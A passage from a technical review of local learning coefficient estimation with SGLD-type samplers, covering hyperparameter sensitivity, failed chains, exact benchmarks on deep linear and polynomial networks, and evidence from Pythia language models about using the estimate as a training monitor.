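If γ is too small, the chain can drift away from the checkpoint, and the estimate may then describe a different region. If γ is too large, the estimate is too low, as in the quadratic example, but the loss trace still looks normal because the chain settles quickly.

When chains diverge or move to lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. However, they set γ to 100 for the digit classifier and the small language model.

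In Cai's experiments on u²v², the estimate stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 for every γ (the strength of the pull toward the starting point) from 0.0004 to 1. It fell to 0.33 at γ = 25 and jumped to 1.73 at γ = 400, probably because the pull kept the chain at a higher loss than the minimum. So a strong pull lowers the estimate at a true minimum but can raise it at a checkpoint that isn't one.

A higher nβ also keeps the chain local. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends raising nβ before adding any pull. A higher nβ brings the estimate closer to the limit in the LLC's definition, but the chain moves less and its average is noisier. Urdshals and colleagues did the opposite for Pythia, choosing a low nβ and a strong pull.

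Even a perfect sampler gives a biased estimate at finite nβ. When m, the whole number from the volume law, is above 1, the estimate is too low by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For m = 2 and nβ = 10,000 this is 0.11, which is large for a coefficient of 0.5 but negligible for one of 100. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes measuring at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ) and extending the line to zero. This multiplies the sampling work and assumes that every chain has settled. The pull also affects the bias, and in Cai's example the actual shortfall is 0.07.

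### Minibatches, chains and data

Small minibatches add noise that the sampler does not account for. The sampler deliberately adds noise of variance ε to each parameter, and the minibatch gradient adds further variance of ε²(nβ)²v/(4b), where b is the minibatch size and v is the variance of that parameter's gradient across examples. For the million-parameter deep linear networks in the table, with b = 500, this extra variance would be 13 percent of ε if v were 1. The extra noise spreads the draws too widely and pushes the estimate up, and the loss trace would not reveal it.

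Lau and colleagues tested this on a small nonlinear network by comparing SGLD on minibatches of 32 with MALA on the full dataset. The two methods' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. However, the network itself generated the labels without noise, so at the checkpoint every example's gradient was zero, and so was v. The same is true of the deep linear networks. Text is never that predictable, so these tests are weak evidence of how much minibatch noise inflates estimates for language models.

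Running more chains reduces random error and shows how much the estimate varies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives four to eight as typical, and Lau and colleagues ran 20 for their small language model. More chains don't remove bias. Since every chain starts at the same checkpoint, chains that are all too short will give similar estimates that are too low.

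The LLC is defined relative to a data distribution, so the choice of data doesn't bias the estimate in any one direction. For monitoring, it matters that the data stay the same. If engineers add more code to the training mixture halfway through a run and the monitor samples from the current mixture, the estimate can change even if the network hasn't. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses one fixed loss function for all its estimates when comparing models trained with different settings. Similarly, Lau and colleagues trained classifiers with different penalties on large weights but left the penalty out of the sampler's loss.

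Measuring with a fixed loss can lower the estimate, because a checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss it was trained on but on a slope of the loss used for measurement. The same can happen when an overfitted network is measured on held-out text.

### Loss traces and failed chains

A loss trace plots the loss at each draw. It is the main check on a chain, but two of the patterns below can look normal.

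| Loss trace | Likely cause | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Still climbing slowly at the end | Too few steps, or steps too small | Too low |
| Flat almost at once, barely above the start | Pull too strong, or steps close to zero | Too low |
| Spikes or a runaway rise | Steps too large | Too high, then no valid number |
| Flat, but far above the start | nβ too small | No longer local |
| Falls below the start | Unfinished checkpoint and weak pull | Too low or negative |
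| Rises, then drops to a lower level | Chain has moved to another solution | Too low or negative |

Divergence is the easiest failure to catch. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that when the step is too large, preconditioned SGLD returns invalid numbers or estimates far above d/2, the maximum for a model with d parameters. Plain SGLD can instead return a plausible but wrong estimate. They count the more obvious failure as an advantage, and it is one for an unattended monitor.

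Negative estimates are common early in training. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured them after every epoch (one pass through the data). With the usual baseline, the average estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch and stayed negative through the eighth. Cai used an nβ of 10,000, so after the first epoch the sampled losses must have averaged 0.32 below the checkpoint's training loss of 0.79.

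A chain can also move from one solution to another that fits better. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. In its solutions, the weights for the different inputs point to the corners of a regular polygon, such as a pentagon or hexagon. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a lower loss of 0.0482. Chen and colleagues set the step sizes by hand for each group of solutions.

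Suppose a chain starts at the pentagon, moves to the hexagon and stays there. If the pull toward the starting point is weak, the estimate is the hexagon's coefficient minus nβ times the difference in loss. With a million data points, the estimate is about −1,480, which is obviously wrong. With a thousand, nβ is 145 and the estimate is 5.5, which is believable but below the true coefficients of both solutions. If the chain moved during burn-in, the remaining draws would also form a flat trace, so a monitor has to keep the whole trace and look for sudden drops.

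In the ResNet experiments, removing failed chains by hand only widened the error bars. In a monitor, it would also leave gaps at checkpoints with unusually steep directions, where chains diverge, which may be when something is changing.

### Fixed settings or new settings at each checkpoint

Monitoring requires comparing checkpoints, which is a reason to use the same sampler settings for all of them. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, calibrating the sampler once for each set of experiments and using those settings at every checkpoint of every run in the set. But settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another. When they shared settings among deep linear networks of similar size, acceptance varied widely and was low enough in some networks to suggest unstable chains. They attribute this to differences in local geometry between models and between regions of the same parameter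 space.

Retuning the sampler for each experiment avoids unstable chains but makes the estimates hard to compare. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports five experiments with step sizes from 0.003 to 0.00001, chosen for numerical stability, and chain lengths from 400 to 2,000 steps. If two of these experiments gave different estimates, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from the networks and how much from the sampler's settings.

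*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) uses one compromise combination of step size, nβ and γ for every checkpoint in a run. The researchers swept these settings on a logarithmic scale at several checkpoints until they found a combination that sampled well at all of them. They then applied it to every checkpoint and inspected the loss traces. This works well for studying a finished run, but a live monitor can't do it because the later checkpoints don't exist yet. It would have to use settings from an earlier, similar run, which may no longer fit. The paper leaves the robustness of the procedure and the best way to tune the sampler to future work.

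Another approach is to calibrate the sampler on a network whose coefficient is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this with a deep linear network, choosing settings whose estimates matched the calculated coefficient. On that network, preconditioned SGLD did better than plain SGLD. Within a certain range, it was also insensitive to its two extra settings, the decay rate of the running average and the constant that prevents division by zero, which leaves fewer settings to search. But Lau and colleagues' experience suggests that step sizes found on one network will not transfer reliably to another.

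Someone monitoring a run could fix γ, nβ and the data, which define the posterior, and change only the sampler's step size and chain length. If every chain settled, the estimates would remain comparable because they would all refer to the same kind of posterior. For chains that don't settle, the product of step size and chain length determines which directions contribute to the estimate, so halving the step size without doubling the number of steps would lower it. Preconditioning carries a similar risk because it adjusts the step sizes to recent gradients at every checkpoint, so an unsettled chain could give a different estimate just because the gradients had become smaller.

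### Whether rankings survive

The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons between estimates are reliable when the absolute values aren't. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* found a large effect of γ, but only in a single trained network, so the result can't show whether changing γ would change which of two networks has the higher estimate.

Cai's digit classifiers provide a better test. Cai measured each of the five networks at four localization strengths (γ), the strongest 64 times the weakest. Between epochs 40 and 100, the usual estimate rose in all 20 comparisons, but the size of the rise depended heavily on γ. It averaged 48 at the strongest setting and 417 at the weakest.

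The direction did depend on the baseline. Cai took the same sampled losses and subtracted different reference losses:

| Loss subtracted | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint (the usual choice) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss seen in that chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss seen in the chain at epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

The networks appear to become more complex throughout training with the usual baseline, but simpler with either of the other two. None of the three baselines is the true loss at the local minimum, which nobody knows for a checkpoint taken partway through training. A curve that rises mid-run may therefore only reflect the checkpoints getting closer to a minimum.

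Cai proposes avoiding the baseline by using the variance of the sampled losses, multiplied by (nβ)². Under the theory's assumptions, this also approaches the learning coefficient, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't change it. However, it is very sensitive to minibatch noise, which made up 78 percent of the variance at epoch 40. The measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, but once Cai subtracted the noise, it rose over the same period in all five. A slope at the checkpoint still affects this measure, but increases it instead of making it negative.

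Hitchcock and Hoogland found that, in deep linear networks, preconditioned SGLD ranked estimates correctly more often than plain SGLD, and over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima, while preconditioned SGLD overestimated it at less degenerate ones. Either error exaggerates the difference between two such minima of the same network without reversing their order, but the errors could change the order between different networks.

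Cai recommends measuring at several localization strengths (γ) and looking for features that persist across them. A monitor based on this advice would run a separate set of chains for each value of γ and raise an alert only if the estimate moves in the same direction at two or more values.

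## Accuracy where the true value is known

Checking the accuracy of an LLC estimate requires the true value, which is rarely known for deep networks. Calculating it exactly usually requires a resolution of singularities, an algebraic procedure that rewrites the loss near its minimum as a product of powers. Such a rewriting always exists, but finding it for a large model is impractical. Most accuracy tests use deep linear networks because a formula gives their coefficient directly.

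### Aoyagi's formula

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, which makes the model singular. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of such networks with any number of layers and any widths.

Let the layers have sizes H₀ (the inputs) to H_N (the outputs), and let r be the rank of the matrix the network has to learn. Each layer then has a spare width Δ = H − r. The formula uses only the narrowest layers, a set of ℓ + 1 of them chosen to meet these conditions:

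- Every spare width in the set is smaller than every spare width outside it.
- The spare widths in the set have a sum S of at least ℓ times the largest of them.
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest spare width outside the set.

Let P be the sum of the products of spare widths over all pairs of layers in the set, and let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

λ = (r(H₀ + H_N) − r²)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + P/2

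For example, suppose a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has to learn a matrix of rank 1. All three spare widths are 2, so the set contains every layer, which gives ℓ = 2, S = 6, a = 2 and P = 12. The coefficient is therefore 2.5 + 0 − 4.5 + 6 = 4. The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have a coefficient of 9. A single 3 × 3 matrix is regular and has a coefficient of 4.5, so adding the second matrix doubles the number of parameters but lowers the coefficient by 0.5.

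The formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, and the LLC at a particular solution can be higher. In the example, the LLC is 4 if neither matrix is invertible and 4.5 if one of them is.

### Random networks of up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks at six sizes. They drew the weights from a Gaussian and, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random rank. They used each network to label its own training data, without noise, and started the sampler from that network's weights.

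| Approximate parameters | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Data points | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1 million | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1 million | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1 million | 54 |

The estimates follow the formula closely at all six sizes. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but give no averages. They report 600 experiments, including failed ones, but the runs in the table add up to 545. If they tried 100 networks at each size, 46 of the 55 missing runs were at the largest size. They attribute some of the missing runs to diverging chains but don't say how many.

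Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the comparison scores a local estimate against the lowest coefficient of any perfect solution, which is only a lower bound on the local value. If the small network above had an invertible first matrix and a second matrix of rank 1, a correct estimate of 4.5 would look 12.5 percent too high. In very deep networks of equal width that have to output zero, the two values can differ by almost a factor of two. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small. The close match between the estimates and the lower bound suggests that it usually was, although estimates that were slightly too low could have hidden a difference.

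In a second set of runs, Lau and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and estimated the LLC at the final weights. The estimates were again accurate. They took this as reassurance about using the same data for training and measurement, but the test could not have shown how overfitting affects the estimate. Their labels contain no noise, so the true weights already have zero error and the networks could not overfit.

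### An estimate that moves when the coefficient doesn't

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, an earlier report of these experiments, Furman and Lau (2024) also estimated the LLC of deep linear networks during training. The networks had five inputs and five outputs and started from small weights, which makes them learn a matrix one rank at a time. The loss fell in steps, and the LLC estimate rose at each drop.

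If the hidden layers have more than ten units, Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of 12.5 at every rank from 0 to 5, so the true value doesn't change during training. The rise in the estimate probably came from the sampler's limited resolution. Furman and Lau ran only 100 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁶, so directions with a curvature well below 9 would have contributed little, and most directions are that flat until the network learns to use them. The estimate reflected real changes in the network, but probably not changes in the LLC.

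They also replaced the labels at every checkpoint with the network's own outputs, which makes any checkpoint a perfect minimum and removes the problem of negative estimates. However, the estimate then describes how the network could change without altering its current behaviour, rather than how well the data constrain the network.

### Two checks on nonlinear networks

For networks with nonlinear units, Lau and colleagues had no true values to compare against, so they tested for consistency. Their comparison of minibatch SGLD with full-batch sampling, described above, used a network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The agreement between the two methods shows that using minibatches changed the estimate little in that network. Both estimates could still be wrong, since both methods used the same step size and would share any error from short chains.

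The other check used the rescaling symmetry described earlier. Dividing a layer's incoming weights and biases by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the function and the true LLC unchanged, though it changes some older flatness measures. Lau and colleagues varied α over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within its sampling error.

The researchers had to set each layer's step size by hand, using the known value of α. The layer with the shrunken weights needs the smaller steps, although the paper prints the two multipliers in the wrong order. The pull towards the checkpoint also breaks the symmetry. At α = 100, it resists a given change in the outgoing connections 10,000 times as strongly as before the rescaling. The estimate can therefore be invariant only when the pull is negligible, and studies of large language models have sampled with a stronger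 pull than that.

### A benchmark with known local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fix the problem of comparing local estimates with a global minimum. They build each network from matrices of 0s and 1s, with at most one 1 in any row or column, so that the ranks of all products of consecutive layers, which determine the LLC, are easy to read off. They then insert random invertible matrices between the layers to hide this simple pattern without changing the LLC. They keep the singular values of these matrices between about 0.6 and 1.6 so that the weights stay numerically manageable.

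The benchmark has two kinds of test point. At "special" points, every layer has the same low rank, the solution is as degenerate as possible, and Aoyagi's formula gives the LLC. At "generic" points, the ranks vary from layer to layer, and computing the LLC from a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. That becomes infeasible for big networks, so the generic tests stop at about 10,000 parameters, while the special ones go up to 100 million.

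The benchmark compared five samplers, with 100 networks per test and one chain of 50,000 steps for each network:

- plain SGLD
- preconditioned SGLD
- AdamSGLD, which sets a step size for each parameter and also averages recent gradients
- SGHMC, which gives the parameters momentum and friction
- SGNHT, which also has momentum but adjusts the friction as it runs

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But for plain SGLD on networks of 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. Preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from one network to another. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000.

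Separate step sizes probably help because the steepness of the loss in one layer depends on the weights in all the others, so a single step size rarely suits the whole network. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer preconditioned SGLD to AdamSGLD because failures are easier to spot with preconditioned SGLD. When the step is too large, AdamSGLD gets worse gradually while its loss traces look normal.

They scored ordering separately, as the share of pairs of networks whose estimates were in the right order. On this measure, AdamSGLD shared preconditioned SGLD's advantage, and both ordered networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This makes sense because steps that are too small lower all the estimates without necessarily changing their order.

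But the ordering test is easier than comparing checkpoints from one training run. By Aoyagi's formula, coefficients in the 10-million-parameter class can range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, mostly because the widths vary fourfold. Two checkpoints of one network might differ by only a few percent.

The results at generic points make it harder to choose a sampler. On these small networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of point, and AdamSGLD shared preconditioned SGLD's tendency to overestimate at generic points. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. One possible cause is that their preconditioned sampler omits a correction term. Without it, the sampler spends too long where its steps are small, which is where gradients are large and the loss tends to be higher. Nobody knows whether the bias persists in large networks, because the true values at generic points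 can't be computed there.

### Exact answers for two parameters

Exact values are also available for some tiny nonlinear models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes them for any two-parameter model whose loss behaves like a polynomial near the minimum.

The method plots each term w1^a w2^b of the polynomial as the point (a, b). It fills in everything above and to the right of these points, then fills any gaps that keep the region from being convex. The diagonal from the origin enters this region at some point (δ, δ), and the coefficient is 1/δ if the coordinates suit the loss. For w1²w2⁴, the diagonal enters at (4, 4), which gives the coefficient of 1/4 found earlier.

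In some coordinates, the Newton polyhedron gives the wrong coefficient. For the loss (w1 − w2)², the diagonal enters the polyhedron at (1, 1), which suggests a coefficient of 1. Replacing w2 with w1 + w2 turns the loss into w2², and the diagonal then enters at (2, 2), which gives the correct value of 1/2. The algorithm finds such substitutions automatically. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that it always finishes, unlike earlier versions of the method.

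They used it to test SGLD on small polynomial networks. Each network applies the same 2 × 2 matrix, built from two parameters, at every layer and raises the signals to a fixed power between layers. The table shows the results when that power is two, measured where both parameters are zero.

| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
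| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for cubing and fourth powers, and some of the largest networks returned invalid numbers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout and acknowledge that SGLD is sensitive to them. The chains were almost certainly too short. In 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.00001, the noise moves each parameter by only about 0.3. With five layers, the lowest-degree term in the loss has degree 62, so the loss stays near zero until a parameter gets close to 1. Better tuning would surely improve the estimates, but a monitor that uses the same settings for every checkpoint could also produce estimates that are too low.

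The results also show how well SGLD ranks networks when its absolute estimates are inaccurate. Across the three powers, ten different networks have valid estimates, and SGLD ordered 42 of the 45 possible pairs correctly. In the three pairs it reversed, the larger true coefficient was 25 to 40 percent above the smaller one. Differences of that size would matter a great deal in a training run.

### A different baseline

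Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, propose replacing the loss at the checkpoint with a different baseline. They draw parameter settings from the ordinary posterior, at β = 1, average the probability that these settings give to each data point, and compute the total loss of the averaged predictions. They subtract this baseline from WBIC, the average total loss at β = 1/log n, and divide the difference by log n.

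One test used 750 data points and a mixture of two Poisson distributions with a true coefficient of 0.75. The new estimator averaged 0.758 with a variance of 0.0043. Watanabe's two-temperature formula had variances between 0.007 and 0.053, depending on the temperatures. A third method, which uses the variance of the sampled losses, had the lowest bias but a variance of 0.017.

The variance method is also sensitive to stray losses. In one faulty run on a different mixture, where the true value was 1.25, it returned 4.07, while the new estimator returned 1.59. A stray loss distorts a variance more than an average because the variance squares its deviation from the mean. Cai's proposal for avoiding the baseline in neural networks uses the same variance, so it probably shares this weakness.

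Takio and Suzuki tested their method only on small mixtures and normal distributions. For a neural network, it would need a second round of sampling at β = 1 and a record of every data point's probability at each draw. It is a promising way to check a few checkpoints of a small model, but it has not been shown to work on deep networks.

### From linear networks to transformers

An estimator that fails on deep linear networks shouldn't be trusted elsewhere, but success on them is weaker evidence, partly because their geometry is unusually simple. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a deep linear network always equals half the codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of perfect solutions nearby. In the small example, that set has up to 10 dimensions out of 18, so the LLC there is half of the remaining 8, or 4. In general, half the codimension is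 only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, a loss of w⁴ has a codimension of 1 but an LLC of 1/4 rather than 1/2. Deep linear networks contain no cases like this, but the polynomial networks do, and SGLD did badly on them.

The data also make estimation much easier than text would, because the model can match their distribution exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland add noise to the labels, but they estimate the coefficient at the weights that define the target, not at trained weights. Neither benchmark tests a trained checkpoint with noisy labels, which is the usual case in practice.

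Both benchmarks ran the sampler at the standard temperature with a weak pull, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a far lower nβ and a strong pull for Pythia. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the Pythia estimates. On a linear network, researchers can also pick the step size that gives the right answer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland did when they compared special and generic points. For a transformer, they could only compare how stable the estimates were.

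Furman and Lau say that checking accuracy in nonlinear networks will require substantial new mathematics. Researchers could close some of the gaps sooner by training deep linear networks on noisy labels, stopping them before they reach a minimum, and comparing the estimates with the exact coefficient of the solution the networks were approaching. This would measure the error at an unfinished checkpoint, which matters more for monitoring than another accurate estimate at an exact minimum.

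## Whether the estimate works in billion-parameter language models

Nobody can calculate the true LLC of a transformer, so the evidence at this scale is indirect. Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with how well the Pythia models withstand compression, and found that the two matched closely. A year later, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tracked the sampler's chains in one of the same models and found that they moved far enough to change the network's predictions.

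### Compression as a check on the estimate

The argument for using compression is based on interpreting the LLC as a number of bits. If many parameter settings near a checkpoint have almost the same loss, the parameters can be stored imprecisely, and the network should still work after coarse rounding.

Urdshals and colleagues first prove a theorem about a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender transmits a parameter setting, then n data points in a code that uses the setting's predictions. If the network can reproduce the true data distribution exactly, the total message can be only about λ log n longer than one encoded using that distribution.

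The step from messages to rounding is less formal. Rounding d parameters to a grid moves the network somewhere within a small cell around the checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues ask for a cell no larger in volume than the region where the loss is within δ of the checkpoint's. The number of bits needed per parameter is then about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/δ)

A cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the low-loss region, so the formula is only a rough guide. For a fixed δ, it predicts that checkpoints with a higher LLC need more bits.

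To test this, they rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values between −m and m, clipping any weights outside that range. They chose m to keep the loss as low as possible. For each checkpoint, they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, which is roughly where the loss began to climb steeply.

The LLC estimates use the preconditioned sampler and settings described earlier (nβ = 30 and γ = 300) on the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. Each estimate used four chains and minibatches of 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. The chains ran for 200 steps in models below a billion parameters and 100 steps in larger ones. The step size fell from 0.001 for the 14-million-parameter model to 0.000003 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so estimates for models of different sizes are hard to compare, and Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model.

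The number of grid intervals a checkpoint needed rose almost linearly with its LLC estimate. Straight-line fits had R² values of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, in models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Loss limits other than 0.5 gave similar curves. The estimates are therefore clearly more than noise, which was far from certain because the chains had only 100 steps in a space with billions of dimensions.

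### What the straight lines leave open

The fits cover only part of each training run. Pythia's training lasted 143,000 steps, but Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They dropped the later ones "because of apparent instability in the original training runs". At step 90,000, their rounding method failed for two of the small models. They also left some of the remaining points out of the fits.

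These choices are reasonable in a study of compression, but they exclude the part of the runs that a monitor would need to watch. At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter model had a very large LLC estimate, which Urdshals and colleagues suspected was due to training instability. The estimate may have correctly detected a problem in training, or the sampling chain may have failed. They didn't investigate which.

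Training time could also explain the straight lines. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the LLC estimate rises smoothly with the training step, so plotting the required grid against the step gives similar curves. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would appear to track compressibility in this comparison. Urdshals and colleagues did not test whether the LLC estimate predicts compressibility better than the step number or the loss does. This matters because a monitor has to add information beyond the loss.

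The slopes also don't fit the formula. If the estimate for the largest model were 1,000, higher than the reported hundreds, dividing it by 6.9 billion parameters would give 0.00000014 bits per parameter at a loss limit of 0.5. A small change of grid, from 100 intervals to 102, adds about 0.03 bits per parameter. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect that the formula predicts, but not its size. Either the true LLC is far larger than the estimates, or something else produces the lines.

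The relation was weaker for other ways of compressing or damaging the weights:

| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Almost linear over the fitted checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Rises, but less linearly |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly rises, but levels off late in the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
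| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance for noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Results too erratic to compare |

The equal-noise result is the most awkward because the pull in the localized posterior also treats every weight alike. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the weights' size during training complicate the interpretation.

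They acknowledge the gaps in the theory of SGLD and the sensitivity to temperature described earlier. They also call values in the hundreds unrealistic for models this large. Their comparisons depend on the hypothesis that, under fixed settings, the temperature doesn't distort the ranking of a single model's checkpoints.

### How far the chains move

Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets in strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", at all 154 of its released checkpoints. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately. They perturbed one component at a time and, in some experiments, the whole model.

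They first defined a region in which a perturbed model still counts as the same model. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have shifted from the checkpoint's, must average at most 0.02 nats (natural-log units). The loss may change by at most 0.1 and the accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half the size of its typical weight.

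Next they ran plain SGLD with the devinterp library's settings. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, for a total of 24 conditions, and ran two chains of 160 steps for each. The nβ value of 636 is standard for their 5,475 closing brackets. The table gives medians at the chains' endpoints, and its last two rows show other settings they tried.

| Step size ε | nβ | γ | Distance moved, in typical weights | Endpoints inside the region | KL from the checkpoint |
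|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| 0.0001 | 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| 0.00001 | 1,700 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 |
| 0.000005–0.000025 | 1.77 | 0.1 or less | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| 0.0000001 | not given | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The injected noise accounts for nearly all of this movement. After 160 steps at the smaller step size, the noise had moved each weight by about 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight in the parts tested. Changing nβ did not change the distance.

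The gradient was weak by comparison, but strong enough to train the model on the brackets. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 in the first row's setting. The LLC estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, its median was −172 for the lower nβ and −544 for the higher. At the larger step size, the full model and the MLPs diverged.

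A stronger pull keeps the chain close, but Ji and colleagues calculate that holding each weight within about 5 percent of its typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient is negligible, and the chain samples only from the Gaussian set by the pull, which they call the prior. The quadratic formula given earlier implies that, with nβ at 636, a direction would need a curvature of about 1,100 to contribute even half of what it should.

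### Inside the region, the estimate is almost all curvature

Ji and colleagues concluded that the draws have to be restricted to the region directly. They drew random Gaussian displacements of a component's weights and discarded any that left the region. They also replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which rules out negative estimates in the same way as Furman and Lau's relabelling. The curvature of this loss at the checkpoint equals the Fisher information.

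They could therefore compute each estimate twice on the same draws, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation. When the displacements were 2.5 percent of a typical weight, the average rise in loss differed from the quadratic value by a median of 0.04 percent. At 10 percent of a typical weight, the difference was 0.65 percent. At 40 percent it was nearly 10 percent, but in more than four-fifths of those cases some draws had left the region.

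At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave almost the same order as ranking them by the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions (rank correlation 0.997, where 1 means identical order). So on this task a researcher could skip the posterior sampling and measure curvature instead. The features that make singular learning theory distinctive, such as directions where the loss rises like x⁴, made almost no difference to the ranking.

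The strict region partly guarantees this, because any smooth loss is approximately quadratic close enough to its minimum, unless the curvature there is zero. The theory describes the limit of unlimited data, where extremely flat directions eventually matter. But with an engineer's finite dataset and these settings, the estimate adds little information beyond the curvature.

With a true LLC, the soft count of constrained directions should also level off as nβ grows relative to γ. Ji and colleagues computed the spread of curvatures for every component at every checkpoint and found no levelling off. They measured distances in units of a typical weight and raised nβ/γ in tenfold steps. The typical estimate grew about fourfold when the ratio reached 100,000 and again at 1 million, then 6.7-fold at 10 million and 8.4-fold at 100 million. The curvatures have no gap between constrained and free directions,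 so the count depends on where the user's settings put the cutoff.

Using the same cutoff for every checkpoint reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the curvatures changed in distribution as well as in size between step 8,000 and the end of training. For a typical component, the ratio of the final estimate to the estimate at step 8,000 is only about half as large at nβ/γ = 1 million as at very low values of nβ/γ. This is evidence against the hypothesis that fixed settings keep the temperature from distorting comparisons between checkpoints.

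Even the direction of the trend is in doubt. The Fisher trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late in the run, whereas the Pythia estimates of Urdshals and colleagues mostly rise throughout. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different data and different units for the weights, and one examined components while the other examined whole models.

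### Whether the estimate finds the components that matter

Ji and colleagues also checked the estimates independently by switching components off and measuring how the predictions changed. This method had identified 26 components that carry out the bracket matching. At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger effects when switched off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, though that test had just 177 closing brackets.

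The ranking also depends on how the researcher scales the weights. For their main estimates, Ji and colleagues perturbed each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they instead perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, the new ranking of components correlated with the old one at 0.72, and agreement with the switching-off test rose from 0.64 to 0.86. The true LLC would be the same under either scaling.

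During training, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in its effect, typically at 0.51 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But pairing each component's trace with the median effect across all components instead gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

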